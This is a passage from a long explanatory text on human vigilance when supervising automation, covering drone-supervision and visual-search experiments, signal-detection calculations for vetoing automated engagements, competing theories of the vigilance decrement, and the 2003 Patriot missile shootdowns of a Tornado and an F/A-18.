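Wohleber and colleagues (2019) measured performance and reliance on automation together over a longer period. They had 131 students at the University of Central Florida supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The software flew the drones, and the workload was light, at about two tasks a minute. The two most important tasks came up about 60 times each. In one, participants had 30 seconds to count the green diamonds among other symbols on a map. In the other, they saw a picture of tanks and had 20 seconds to decide whether the software had marked the right ones for attack. The enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape from the friendly ones.

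The software recommended an answer each time, and the participant confirmed it or chose another. The recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 people and 60% for the other 64. The tank task resembles authorizing a shot in semi-automatic mode, although a real operator would want more reliable recommendations.

Accuracy on the tank task fell, but later than expected from vigilance research. With the less reliable software, it was fairly stable for 45 minutes, was lower for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Participants could see the drones approaching the ends of their routes, so they may have made a final effort. With the more reliable software, the drop was shorter. Performance in counting diamonds showed no lasting decline in the second hour. The table shows how far average accuracy was above or below its level in the first 15 minutes, in standardized units (0.2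 is conventionally a small change and 0.8 a large one).

| Minutes | Tanks, 86.7% reliable | Tanks, 60% reliable | Diamonds, 86.7% reliable | Diamonds, 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.95 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | −0.28 |
| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 | −0.81 | −1.05 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
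| 105–120 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The scores fluctuate too much for attention alone to explain them. Two separate groups got worse at counting diamonds between 15 and 30 minutes, recovered, and got worse again between 45 and 60. Each 15-minute period had only seven to nine pictures of each kind, so a few hard ones could have lowered everyone's score. Hard pictures may also explain why both groups' scores on the tank pictures fell by about the same amount between 75 and 90 minutes. The large drop after that in the group with poor software is harder to explain this way, because the other group was already recovering.

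Complacency does not seem to explain the decline either. Wohleber and colleagues found that on the tank task, participants accepted the software's recommendations less often as the two hours went on, even when the software was good. The researchers had expected tired people to rely on it more. Instead, participants went from accepting too many recommendations to accepting too few. The researchers suggest that tired participants came to see checking the software as one more job and began to ignore the software.

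A simpler explanation may be that acceptance fell because some participants were guessing. The tank task had only two answers, "authorize" and "do not authorize", so anyone who stopped looking and pressed a button at random would agree with the software half the time, whatever they thought of it. Participants also left more pictures unopened after the first 45 minutes, which suggests that some were losing interest. On either explanation, performance got worse while people were relying on the automation less, so a decline over a watch need not come from growing trust.

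Operators may also stay more vigilant when they can act on what the display shows than when they only wait to object. In an earlier drone simulation by Parsons, Warm and colleagues, participants could use the mouse to destroy the threats they detected, and their detection did not decline.

### Rare targets in short searches

People miss rare targets even when they have just started looking. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of checking luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

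The low-prevalence effect resembles what Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969, when people who saw fewer signals made fewer reports of every kind. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are usually brief, while the images a radiologist examines stay on the screen until the radiologist moves on. The low-prevalence effect shows that people miss rare things even when they have time to look again.

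The strongest evidence that this effect is separate from time on watch comes from a game in which players searched luggage for forbidden items. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed millions of these searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The same players were looking for both kinds of item, so tiredness is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Some rare items may have been harder to recognize. Players also had less chance to learn what rare items looked like, a disadvantage shared by an operator who has never seen a particular kind of machine error.

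Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe showed the same breast X-rays to specialists in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the X-rays were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), which tests inserted practice targets, calls the effect "particularly stubborn" and cites evidence of it among airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

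Most of the effect seems to come from a shift in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches in which targets appeared about half the time and searches in which they appeared 1 to 30% of the time. When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by about 1.8 times the usual spread in people's scores, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not differ reliably. Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

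The true shift is probably somewhat smaller. Reported effects tended to be largest in small studies, which is common when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. People also shifted their criterion more when the experimenter told them after every search whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing there. An operator on a quiet watch gets no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies that give it constantly may overstate the problem in many real jobs.

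People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare. Some misses in simple laboratory searches come from haste, since a person who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may press the key again before realizing that the target is there. People often catch such mistakes when they can correct their last answer, but an operator with only a few seconds to stop a launch may not get that chance.

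In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the computer asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on searches with a target, the 10% group was more likely to report mind wandering. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how common the targets were hardly improved their predictions of who would miss one.

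They did not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, partly because several of their statistical models fitted about equally well. If lapses caused most of the misses, the usual formulas should give a lower sensitivity for rare targets, as they do for the inattentive watcher in the earlier example, but Caruso and colleagues found at most a small difference. Lapses probably account for some of the effect, but a stricter criterion seems to account for more of it.

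*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which 125 people in all had to pick out the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The result suggests that people can see most of the targets they miss.

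Nearly all of this research uses still pictures. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, contrast it with jobs such as lifeguarding, in which people watch a changing scene continuously. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* reports that the effect also occurs in moving displays, and does not attribute it to people giving up the search too early. A radar console that shows tracks moving slowly for hours falls between a set of luggage pictures and a Clock Test, and researchers have studied that combination much less.

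### The best cut-off for a rare error

Some of this strictness is sensible, and we can calculate how much with Gawron's formula. The best β is the odds against a signal multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in non-signals to the stakes in signals. β compares the heights of the two curves at the cut-off, so it has to be converted into c, the position of the cut-off.

With the non-signal peak at 0 and the signal peak at d′, the heights of the two curves at a point x are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − d′)²/2). Dividing the second by the first gives exp(d′x − d′²/2), which is the same as exp(d′(x − d′/2)). The expression x − d′/2 is the distance from the midpoint, or c. Therefore β = exp(d′c), and

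c = ln β/d′

Suppose that a machine makes a mistake in one engagement out of 1,000 and that the operator can tell mistaken engagements from correct ones with a d′ of 3, which is very good discrimination. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the optimal β is 999 and ln β is 6.9, so c is 2.3. The cut-off then lies 3.8 standard deviations above the non-signal peak and 0.8 above the signal peak. Only about 21% of signals exceed it, so even the best possible observer, alert and trying hard, would miss nearly four-fifths of the machine's mistakes.

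If the stake in a mistaken engagement is 1,000 times as large, the rarity and the stakes cancel out. β is then about 1 and c about 0, which puts the cut-off halfway between the peaks. Hits rise to about 93% and false alarms to about 7%. Because the false-alarm rate applies to 999 of every 1,000 engagements, false alarms far outnumber hits. The table shows the results for 100,000 engagements, of which 100 are mistaken.

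| Stake in a mistaken engagement, compared with a correct one | Best β | Best c | Mistaken engagements stopped, out of 100 | Correct engagements stopped, out of 99,900 | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 999 | 2.3 | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| 10 times | 100 | 1.5 | 49 | 120 | 29% |
| 100 times | 10 | 0.8 | 77 | 1,170 | 6% |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 0 | 93 | 6,670 | 1.4% |

In the bottom row, the operator follows the right policy but still makes about 70 unnecessary stops for every necessary one. Few organizations would tolerate this for long. Commanders might tell the operator to interfere less, or the operator might lose confidence after the first few dozen unnecessary stops. People often ignore alarms with so many false positives, and they could start to ignore the operator too.

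Real observers also seem to give rarity too much weight compared with the stakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Points in an experiment are a weak substitute for the lives of an aircrew, so this may not hold at a console. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that telling operators how serious a mistake would be is enough to set their cut-off correctly.

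### An operator who can stop the shot

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defense, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At the fifth step, the computer acts if the operator approves, which corresponds to authorizing a shot. The calculation above concerns the sixth step, at which the operator has a limited time to veto the action.

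Which row of the table applies depends on what is approaching the battery. If the system is engaging what looks like a ballistic missile aimed at a crowded base, wrongly stopping the shot could kill about as many people as wrongly allowing it, so an ideal operator would rarely interfere. If the target looks like a single slow drone heading for an empty field, and might be an airliner, the operator should stop the shot on much weaker evidence. The stakes also change if the operator can hold fire for a few seconds, look again and then release the weapon. A brief hold does little harm when there is time for it, so operators can accept many more false alarms.

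The prevalence of mistakes also varies. A figure of one mistake in 1,000 might come from tests or from a war in which most of the targets were real. When many airliners are flying and no enemy is attacking, nearly every engagement the machine starts may be a mistake. Even if only half are, β falls to 1 at equal stakes, and the operator with a d′ of 3 should stop 93% of the mistaken ones. So an operator who has learned from thousands of correct engagements that the machine is reliable may use the wrong cut-off when it is much less reliable.

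Given these numbers, investigators cannot conclude after an accident that an operator was inattentive or complacent from the failure to intervene alone. An attentive operator with reasonable grounds to think that the machine was right 999 times in 1,000 would also have let most mistaken engagements proceed. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need to know what the operator looked at, what evidence the display showed and how much time there was to use it.

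The calculation is less reliable at the strict end than its decimal places imply. It assumes both curves keep their normal shape almost four standard deviations from the peak, where nobody could collect enough data to check. It also assumes the operator has a d′ of 3 on the cases the machine got wrong, although operator and machine may be relying on the same radar picture.

Better evidence would improve the trade-off more than greater effort would. If one engagement in 1,000 is mistaken, and missing it is as serious as halting a correct one, raising d′ from 3 to 4 would raise the best observer's hits from 21% to 61%. A separate source of information, such as a voice report from a pilot or a civil flight plan, might achieve this. If d′ is only 1, the best policy at the same stakes is practically never to intervene. Even if a miss were a thousand times as serious as a needless halt, the operator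 would have to halt 31% of correct engagements to stop 69% of the mistaken ones. That operator would face the impossible task Bainbridge described even in the first minute of a watch.

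## From the 1990s: why attention fails over a watch

Hit and false-alarm rates can show that a watcher has become stricter or has lapsed more often, but not why. By 1970 psychologists had several explanations, none of which covered all the data. Norman Mackworth blamed inhibition, the weakening of a response that goes unrewarded. James Deese proposed in 1955 that watchers keep a running average of how often signals have come, and become less ready for them when they are rare. This expectancy theory explains why rare signals go unreported, but not why a telephone call revived detection on the Clock Test. Donald Broadbent proposed that the mind filters what it takes in, and after a long spell on one source the filter briefly admits others. This describes a lapse but does not explain what moves the filter. Other theorists blamed falling arousal, but heart rate and skin conductance, both standard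 measures of arousal, do not reliably correlate with detection. Jane Mackworth added habituation, the weakening of the brain's response to a repeated event. Habituation should matter most when events come quickly, but detection also declines when they come slowly. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a 1962 review found the theories of the time too loosely worded to test, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that no single theory was sufficient.

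### Hard work on a limited supply

Joel Warm and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati came to think that keeping watch is mentally demanding, though most people had assumed it was merely tedious. In their resource theory, telling signals from non-signals draws on a limited supply of mental capacity, and an unbroken watch uses up the supply faster than it can recover. Detection should therefore decline faster when the task is harder. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews made the case in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), using measurements of blood flow in the brain and people's ratings of their workload and stress. They report that watching makes people more distressed and less engaged, and that both changes are greater in harder tasks.

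*Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes the blood-flow experiments. An ultrasound probe at the temple measures how fast blood moves through the artery that carries about 80% of the flow on that side of the brain. In a 1998 experiment by Mayleben and colleagues, people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes. One group looked for pairs of unequal length. Another looked for pairs in which both lines were longer than usual, so they had to remember the usual length. Blood flow slowed as detections declined. It was faster overall in the group that relied on memory, mainly on the right side of the brain. A third group looked at the same lines with nothing to detect, and their blood flow stayed steady.

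Blood flow did not slow in the third group, so sitting in front of a screen for half an hour is not enough to slow it. A general change in heart rate or blood pressure is also an unlikely cause, since it should affect both sides of the brain equally. Active brain tissue produces carbon dioxide, which widens the blood vessels and increases blood flow, so slower flow suggests that the brain was doing less work. People may have run out of capacity or stopped applying it. Comparing them with the third group does not settle which, because that group had no effort to withdraw.

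Warm and colleagues note that reliable warnings of a signal can eliminate the decline. Resource theory easily explains this, because people who trust the warnings can rest between them. However, a warning would also regain the attention of someone whose mind had wandered, so the result does not favor either explanation.

A more basic problem is that nobody has established what the resource is. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one proposal, that active brain cells run short of glucose and that the brain draws on a reserve of glycogen when a task seems to justify it. In some studies, low blood sugar did not affect sustained attention. The reserve could explain this, but it also makes the proposal harder to disprove.

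### A dull task and a drifting mind

Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues argued in 1997 and 1999 that attention fails because the task is monotonous. They suggested that people doing a repetitive task slip into a routine and carry on without really attending to it, a state that psychologists call mindlessness.

To encourage this state, they reversed the usual task. In their go/no-go test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits appear one after another and the participant presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, and they counted how often participants pressed for the excluded digit by mistake. People with more severe brain injuries made more of these errors, and so did healthy people who were absent-minded in everyday life.

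Critics object that the errors may reflect haste. In a typical version, a new digit appears every second or two, and someone used to the rhythm can start to press before recognizing it. Slowing down slightly would prevent many errors without any improvement in attention. Klein and Feltmate cite a 2024 study in which Bedi and colleagues associated the errors with a liberal criterion, meaning that people were too ready to press. Bedi and colleagues also considered the digits too easy to tell apart to test vigilance well. On an ordinary watch, by contrast, watchers are used to doing nothing and usually become less ready to respond.

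The criticism has less force for an air defense operator whose system is in semi-automatic mode, who approves one correct engagement after another and must refuse the rare mistaken one. This task is quite like the go/no-go test, and approving a shot out of habit would be just as dangerous whether the cause was haste or a wandering mind.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested the two theories against each other in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students inspected pictures of electronic parts, 20 a minute for 50 minutes. One part in 20 was faulty, with a dot slightly out of place. Half the students pressed a key only for faulty parts, and the other half pressed it only for good ones. If a routine makes people withdraw their effort, the students who pressed for good parts should have found the work less demanding and less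 stressful.

The two groups gave almost identical workload ratings, both high on a 100-point scale. Both groups also reported more worry and distress, and less engagement, than students who had sorted playing cards. Detection declined in both versions of the task, but less in the reversed one.

But the card sorting lasted only four minutes, and 50 minutes of almost any repetitive work might feel worse. Only 16 people in each version rated their workload, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the versions. High ratings also do not show that attention stayed on the task, since bringing a wandering mind back to a dull screen may feel like hard work.

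The scoring of the reversed version is also a problem, because a student who lapsed and pressed nothing got credit for detecting any faulty part that appeared at that moment. Students in this version failed to press for about 16% of the good parts, while those in the ordinary version wrongly pressed for 3%. If many of the missing presses were lapses, the scoring would have hidden some of the decline.

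In later versions of the account, attention turns to the person's own thoughts as it fades from the task. Minds do wander more in easy tasks than in difficult ones, and more as a task goes on. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute go/no-go test online and interrupted it 15 times to ask where their attention was. From the first third of the test to the last, accuracy fell by about 7% and ratings of mind wandering rose by about a quarter. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (the two changes correlated at −0.48).

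The association is moderate and does not show which change caused the other. Students who noticed themselves making errors may have concluded that they had not been concentrating. The average rating was only 1.6 on a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task). Either most students' minds wandered little, or students were reluctant to admit that they did.

LeDrew, Safati and Smilek (2026), in *Switching between a computer monitor and virtual reality*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with the mind-wandering account. They had 164 students tap a key in time with a pulsing cube, on an ordinary monitor or in a virtual-reality headset. After a short break halfway through, 80 students changed to the other device and 84 continued on the same kind. Reported mind wandering dropped by 22 points out of 100 among those who changed and by only 2 among the others, but the two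 groups did not differ in how much steadier their tapping became.

If wandering thoughts had been the main cause of poor timing, such a large drop in them should have improved it. But the average combines two groups with different results. Tapping was less steady in the headset from the start, and students who moved from the headset to the monitor improved a lot, while those who moved the other way hardly improved. Students may not have counted thoughts about the unfamiliar headset as mind wandering. Keeping time with a cube also differs from detecting a rare signal.

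Klein and Feltmate describe experiments in which vigilance also declined in rats and jumping spiders. Over three periods of about four minutes, the spiders' detection rate fell from roughly 57% to 40%, while that of people in the same study fell from roughly 80% to 70%. Caffeine reduced the decline in spiders. Nobody knows what spiders attend to when they miss a signal, but the result suggests that part of the decline may come from something simpler than daydreaming, such as habituation.

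### Control, and the value of doing something else

Thomson, Besner and Smilek, who would soon dispute the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, tried to combine the two approaches in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They proposed that mental capacity stays constant through a watch and that people's minds wander by default. Keeping capacity on the task requires control, which weakens with time. The theory predicts that performance will suffer most on demanding tasks, because people have enough capacity to daydream and still do an easy task well. It also predicts that control itself will get measurably worse.

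Researchers often measure executive control by asking people which way an arrow points while the arrows beside it point the other way. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that control and vigilance declined together. But Hemmerich and colleagues say the correlation between the two declines is fairly small, and they cite a study in which control did not decline.

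They find the theory's explanation of why control should weaken rather abstract. Thomson and his colleagues suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how unlikely a signal is. If use depleted control, the theory would be just another resource theory, with control as the resource.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues had offered a different explanation in 2013, the opportunity-cost account, which Drody, Pereira and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inattention over time-on-task*. People can do only a few things at once, so they continually weigh the value of what they are doing against that of whatever else they could do. The value of staying with one task generally falls over time, while the alternatives become more appealing. People experience this as boredom and turn their attention elsewhere, so the account treats a lapse as a kind of choice, though not necessarily a conscious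 one.

Tam and Inzlicht found some support for this. People watching a single video were more bored if they had previously been free to switch between several, presumably because they knew what they were missing. In an earlier experiment by Drody's group, students could play a video while watching for repeats in a series of letters. The proportion who had it playing rose from about 18% to 37% by the end, while their hit rate fell. One might expect people who had run out of mental capacity to avoid a second activity. A resource theorist could answer that watching a video is more like rest than extra work.

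### Varying difficulty, interruptions and rewards

Resource theory predicts that performance declines faster in harder tasks, while mindlessness theory predicts that it declines faster in easier ones. Hemmerich and colleagues found studies that support each prediction. In one experiment, performance declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, though other researchers have not always reproduced this result.

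Part of the problem is that "difficult" can mean several things. Making signals fainter tends to increase the decline, while making them more varied has sometimes reduced it. Yet LeDrew and colleagues point out that people have sometimes done worse overall with varied material, even though their performance declined less. An operator who missed 30% of signals all night would show no decline, but would be no more useful to a commander than one who went from missing 15% to missing 30%.

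Results from experiments on memory are similarly mixed. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* (2026) cites one experiment in which accuracy fell more when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember something else. It also cites a set in which performance declined when people had to use both spatial and verbal memory. Other studies found no effect of memory load, and Adams's participants in the 1960s slowed equally whether or not they had numbers to remember. Helton and Russell (2015) argue that a specific kind of mental capacity runs down, not a general store of willpower. That could explain why some memory tasks affect performance and others do not, but only if researchers can identify in advance which capacity a watch requires.

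Performance can recover quickly, which is surprising if capacity drains away slowly. The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment gave people no real rest, but their detection improved sharply. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, which Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that brief, rare breaks work because people drop the goal of the task and then take it up again. That explanation fits a loss of control better than depleted capacity. But McCormack found in 1958 that people's responses sped up more after a longer interruption, as one would expect if they needed rest.

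Rewards should provide a sharper test. If effort uses up a supply, people who try harder for a reward should run out sooner, but if attention drifts towards more rewarding things, making the task more rewarding should slow the decline. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the prospect of money can slow the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues cite another experiment in which rewards helped only briefly.

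Drody and colleagues offered time off. Students watched letters for about 20 minutes and pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one before it. They could play a TED talk above the letters whenever they liked. The researchers told some of them that if they did well they could leave after 20 minutes, and would otherwise have to work for nearly an hour. (In fact everyone stopped after 20 minutes.)

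In a laboratory study of 157 students and an online study of 284, hits fell more slowly among students given the promise, and their use of the video increased more slowly. The online students also rated their motivation during the task. It declined in both groups, but more slowly in the group given the promise.

Hits still fell among students given the promise, only slightly more slowly than among the others. The promise also changed more than the reward. Students who hoped to finish in 20 minutes had less reason to save their energy than students who had signed up for an hour, so a resource theorist could also explain the result. Students without the promise also played the video more, so they may have missed letters because they were doing two things at once.

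The online study excluded about a third of its participants, mostly or entirely for poor scores. It excluded 38% of the group that was not promised a reward and 29% of the group that was. Removing more of the weakest performers from the unrewarded group probably made the two groups look more alike than they were, so the true effect may be larger than reported.

Evidence from work with real stakes is scarce. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which the readers' sensitivity did not fall over time, and they suggest that the consequences of missing a cancer may help maintain performance. But the readers were also experienced, and the images stayed on the screen while they examined them, so the stakes are only one possible reason.

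On balance, the results for rewards and interruptions count against the simplest form of resource theory, in which a fixed supply drains away regardless of what the person wants. So does the recent evidence that people seldom become less able to tell signals from non-signals. Mind wandering and opportunity cost explain lapses better. Neither obviously explains why watchers become stricter about what they report, and the old expectancy theory still seems the best available explanation for that.

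Klein and Feltmate's review appeared in a collection with papers by Hemmerich, Schwartzman and Drody and their colleagues. In the closing editorial, Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that several causes together produce the decrement, including motivation, weakening control and mind wandering. This is probably right, but a theory with so many causes can fit almost any result until someone specifies when each cause will dominate.

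### Less load, more engagement or higher stakes

Designers of a console cannot wait for psychologists to agree, and the accounts lead to different designs.

| Account | What the designer would change | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resource theory | Remove work: show fewer tracks, use clearer symbols and spare the operator from remembering rules | With almost nothing to do, the operator may stop watching |
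| Mindlessness and mind wandering | Add varied work, such as identifying tracks by hand | The extra work may occupy the operator when a mistaken engagement appears |
| Resource control | Prompt the operator to return to the task | The operator may come to answer the prompts by habit |
| Opportunity cost | Make watching more rewarding and the alternatives less so | The operator may pursue the reward at the expense of the real job |

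Suppose 40 airliners are crossing the display on a quiet night. A designer who believed in resource theory might hide every aircraft that was following its flight plan, while one who blamed monotony might ask the operator to check each aircraft against its plan. Hiding the airliners would also remove some of the evidence the operator would need to notice that the machine had mistaken one for a missile.

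The two approaches can sometimes be combined. Showing an airliner's normal speed and height beside the measured ones would make each decision easier without reducing the number of decisions. Adams found that people who made decisions did not slow down, which gives some reason to hope this would work, but none of the experiments described here tested the combination over a long watch.

Raising the stakes is harder. Air defense operators already know a mistake could kill an aircrew. But on nearly every night a careless watch ends the same way as a careful one, so close attention at any given minute may seem to achieve little. Mackworth's participants did not improve when they believed an aircraft had entered a danger zone. The experiments with rewards suggest that a smaller but more immediate consequence, such as early relief for a good score, might work better.

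Such a scheme would need something to score, such as simulated errors inserted into the watch. The score would also have to count unnecessary stops against operators, because if they earned time off only for catching the machine's errors, they would have a reason to stop correct engagements as well. Telling operators how they had done might also help. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, report that regular feedback reduces the decline and that the effect depends on the person's cognitive ability.

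## 2003: the Patriot shootdowns and the US Army's vigilance study

US Patriot units made eleven engagements during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The following year the general who commanded the Army's air defense center asked researchers to look into what he called a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators, and their work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. The published accounts mostly describe crews who noticed an aircraft, mistook it for a threat and reacted quickly, although the project's name suggests bored crews who missed something on their screens.

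### Two seats in a truck

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station whose team lived with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in the cabin, each at a radar display. The tactical control officer sits on the right. The tactical control assistant, on the left, uses a joystick to select or "hook" a target and begin identifying it.

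A symbol on each track shows how the computer has classified it, for example as a ballistic missile, an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's transmissions) or an unknown. For a ballistic missile, the display also shows where it came from and where it is expected to land. The operator can press a tab to call up more data, including the track's speed.

Several batteries report to a battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, where a tactical director coordinates them. The battalion works under an Air Force authority that controls engagements in its airspace.

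John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode they can only stop one, if necessary by aborting a missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Once the crew selects it, they have few chances to influence what the computer does next. The launchers are set separately to standby or ready, and they can fire only on ready, whichever mode the system is in.

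### Logic from a nuclear missile defense

When Hawley asked one of the contractor's engineers where the automatic mode's logic came from, the engineer said it came from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran most of the battle.

That was reasonable for Safeguard, which was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft and a missed warhead would have been a catastrophe. In signal detection theory terms, it could use a low cut-off for firing. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, so the same readiness to fire is much more dangerous. Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning that they handle clear cases well and ambiguous ones unreliably.

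The Army at first recognized this. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about using automatic mode, but it had little effect. The Army later cut crews' training and the amount of experience it required of them.

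Hawley is describing his own ignored advice 25 years later, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But other evidence supports the claim that the Army had warnings, though little of this information reached the people who trained crews. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told reporters that joint tests had revealed problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying tracks.

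### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in Britain), a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, just after it had begun its descent. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the track an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

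The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types in use worldwide, not on those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted form of the IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. The remaining factors included the rules for self-defense and the planning of aircraft routes.

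The inquiry also criticized the crew's training, but it did not criticize the crew themselves. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practiced recognizing generic threats but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, and Hawley's 2007 report at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. The missile's flight time may explain some of the difference, but the three figures are hard to reconcile fully.

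The US investigation similarly found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered crews to put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

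Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. Patriot displays near Karbala showed a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources told him that several batteries were tracking it and that it was predicted to hit one of them, Echo Battery. The track also appeared at the battalion command post. With seconds left, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

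According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system engaged. There was no ballistic missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Hawley thinks the interceptor's seeker looked for a target near the predicted point, found the F/A-18 and hit it.

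US Central Command's summary differs from Hawley's account, in which the director made a mistake about the machine's settings. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the summary says that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary as saying that the command post's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they fired deliberately.

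Riggs reports that nobody had time to open the data page that would have shown whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. That check should have exposed the error if the track came from a misclassified F/A-18, but it might not have if the track came from interference, which could have produced any apparent speed.

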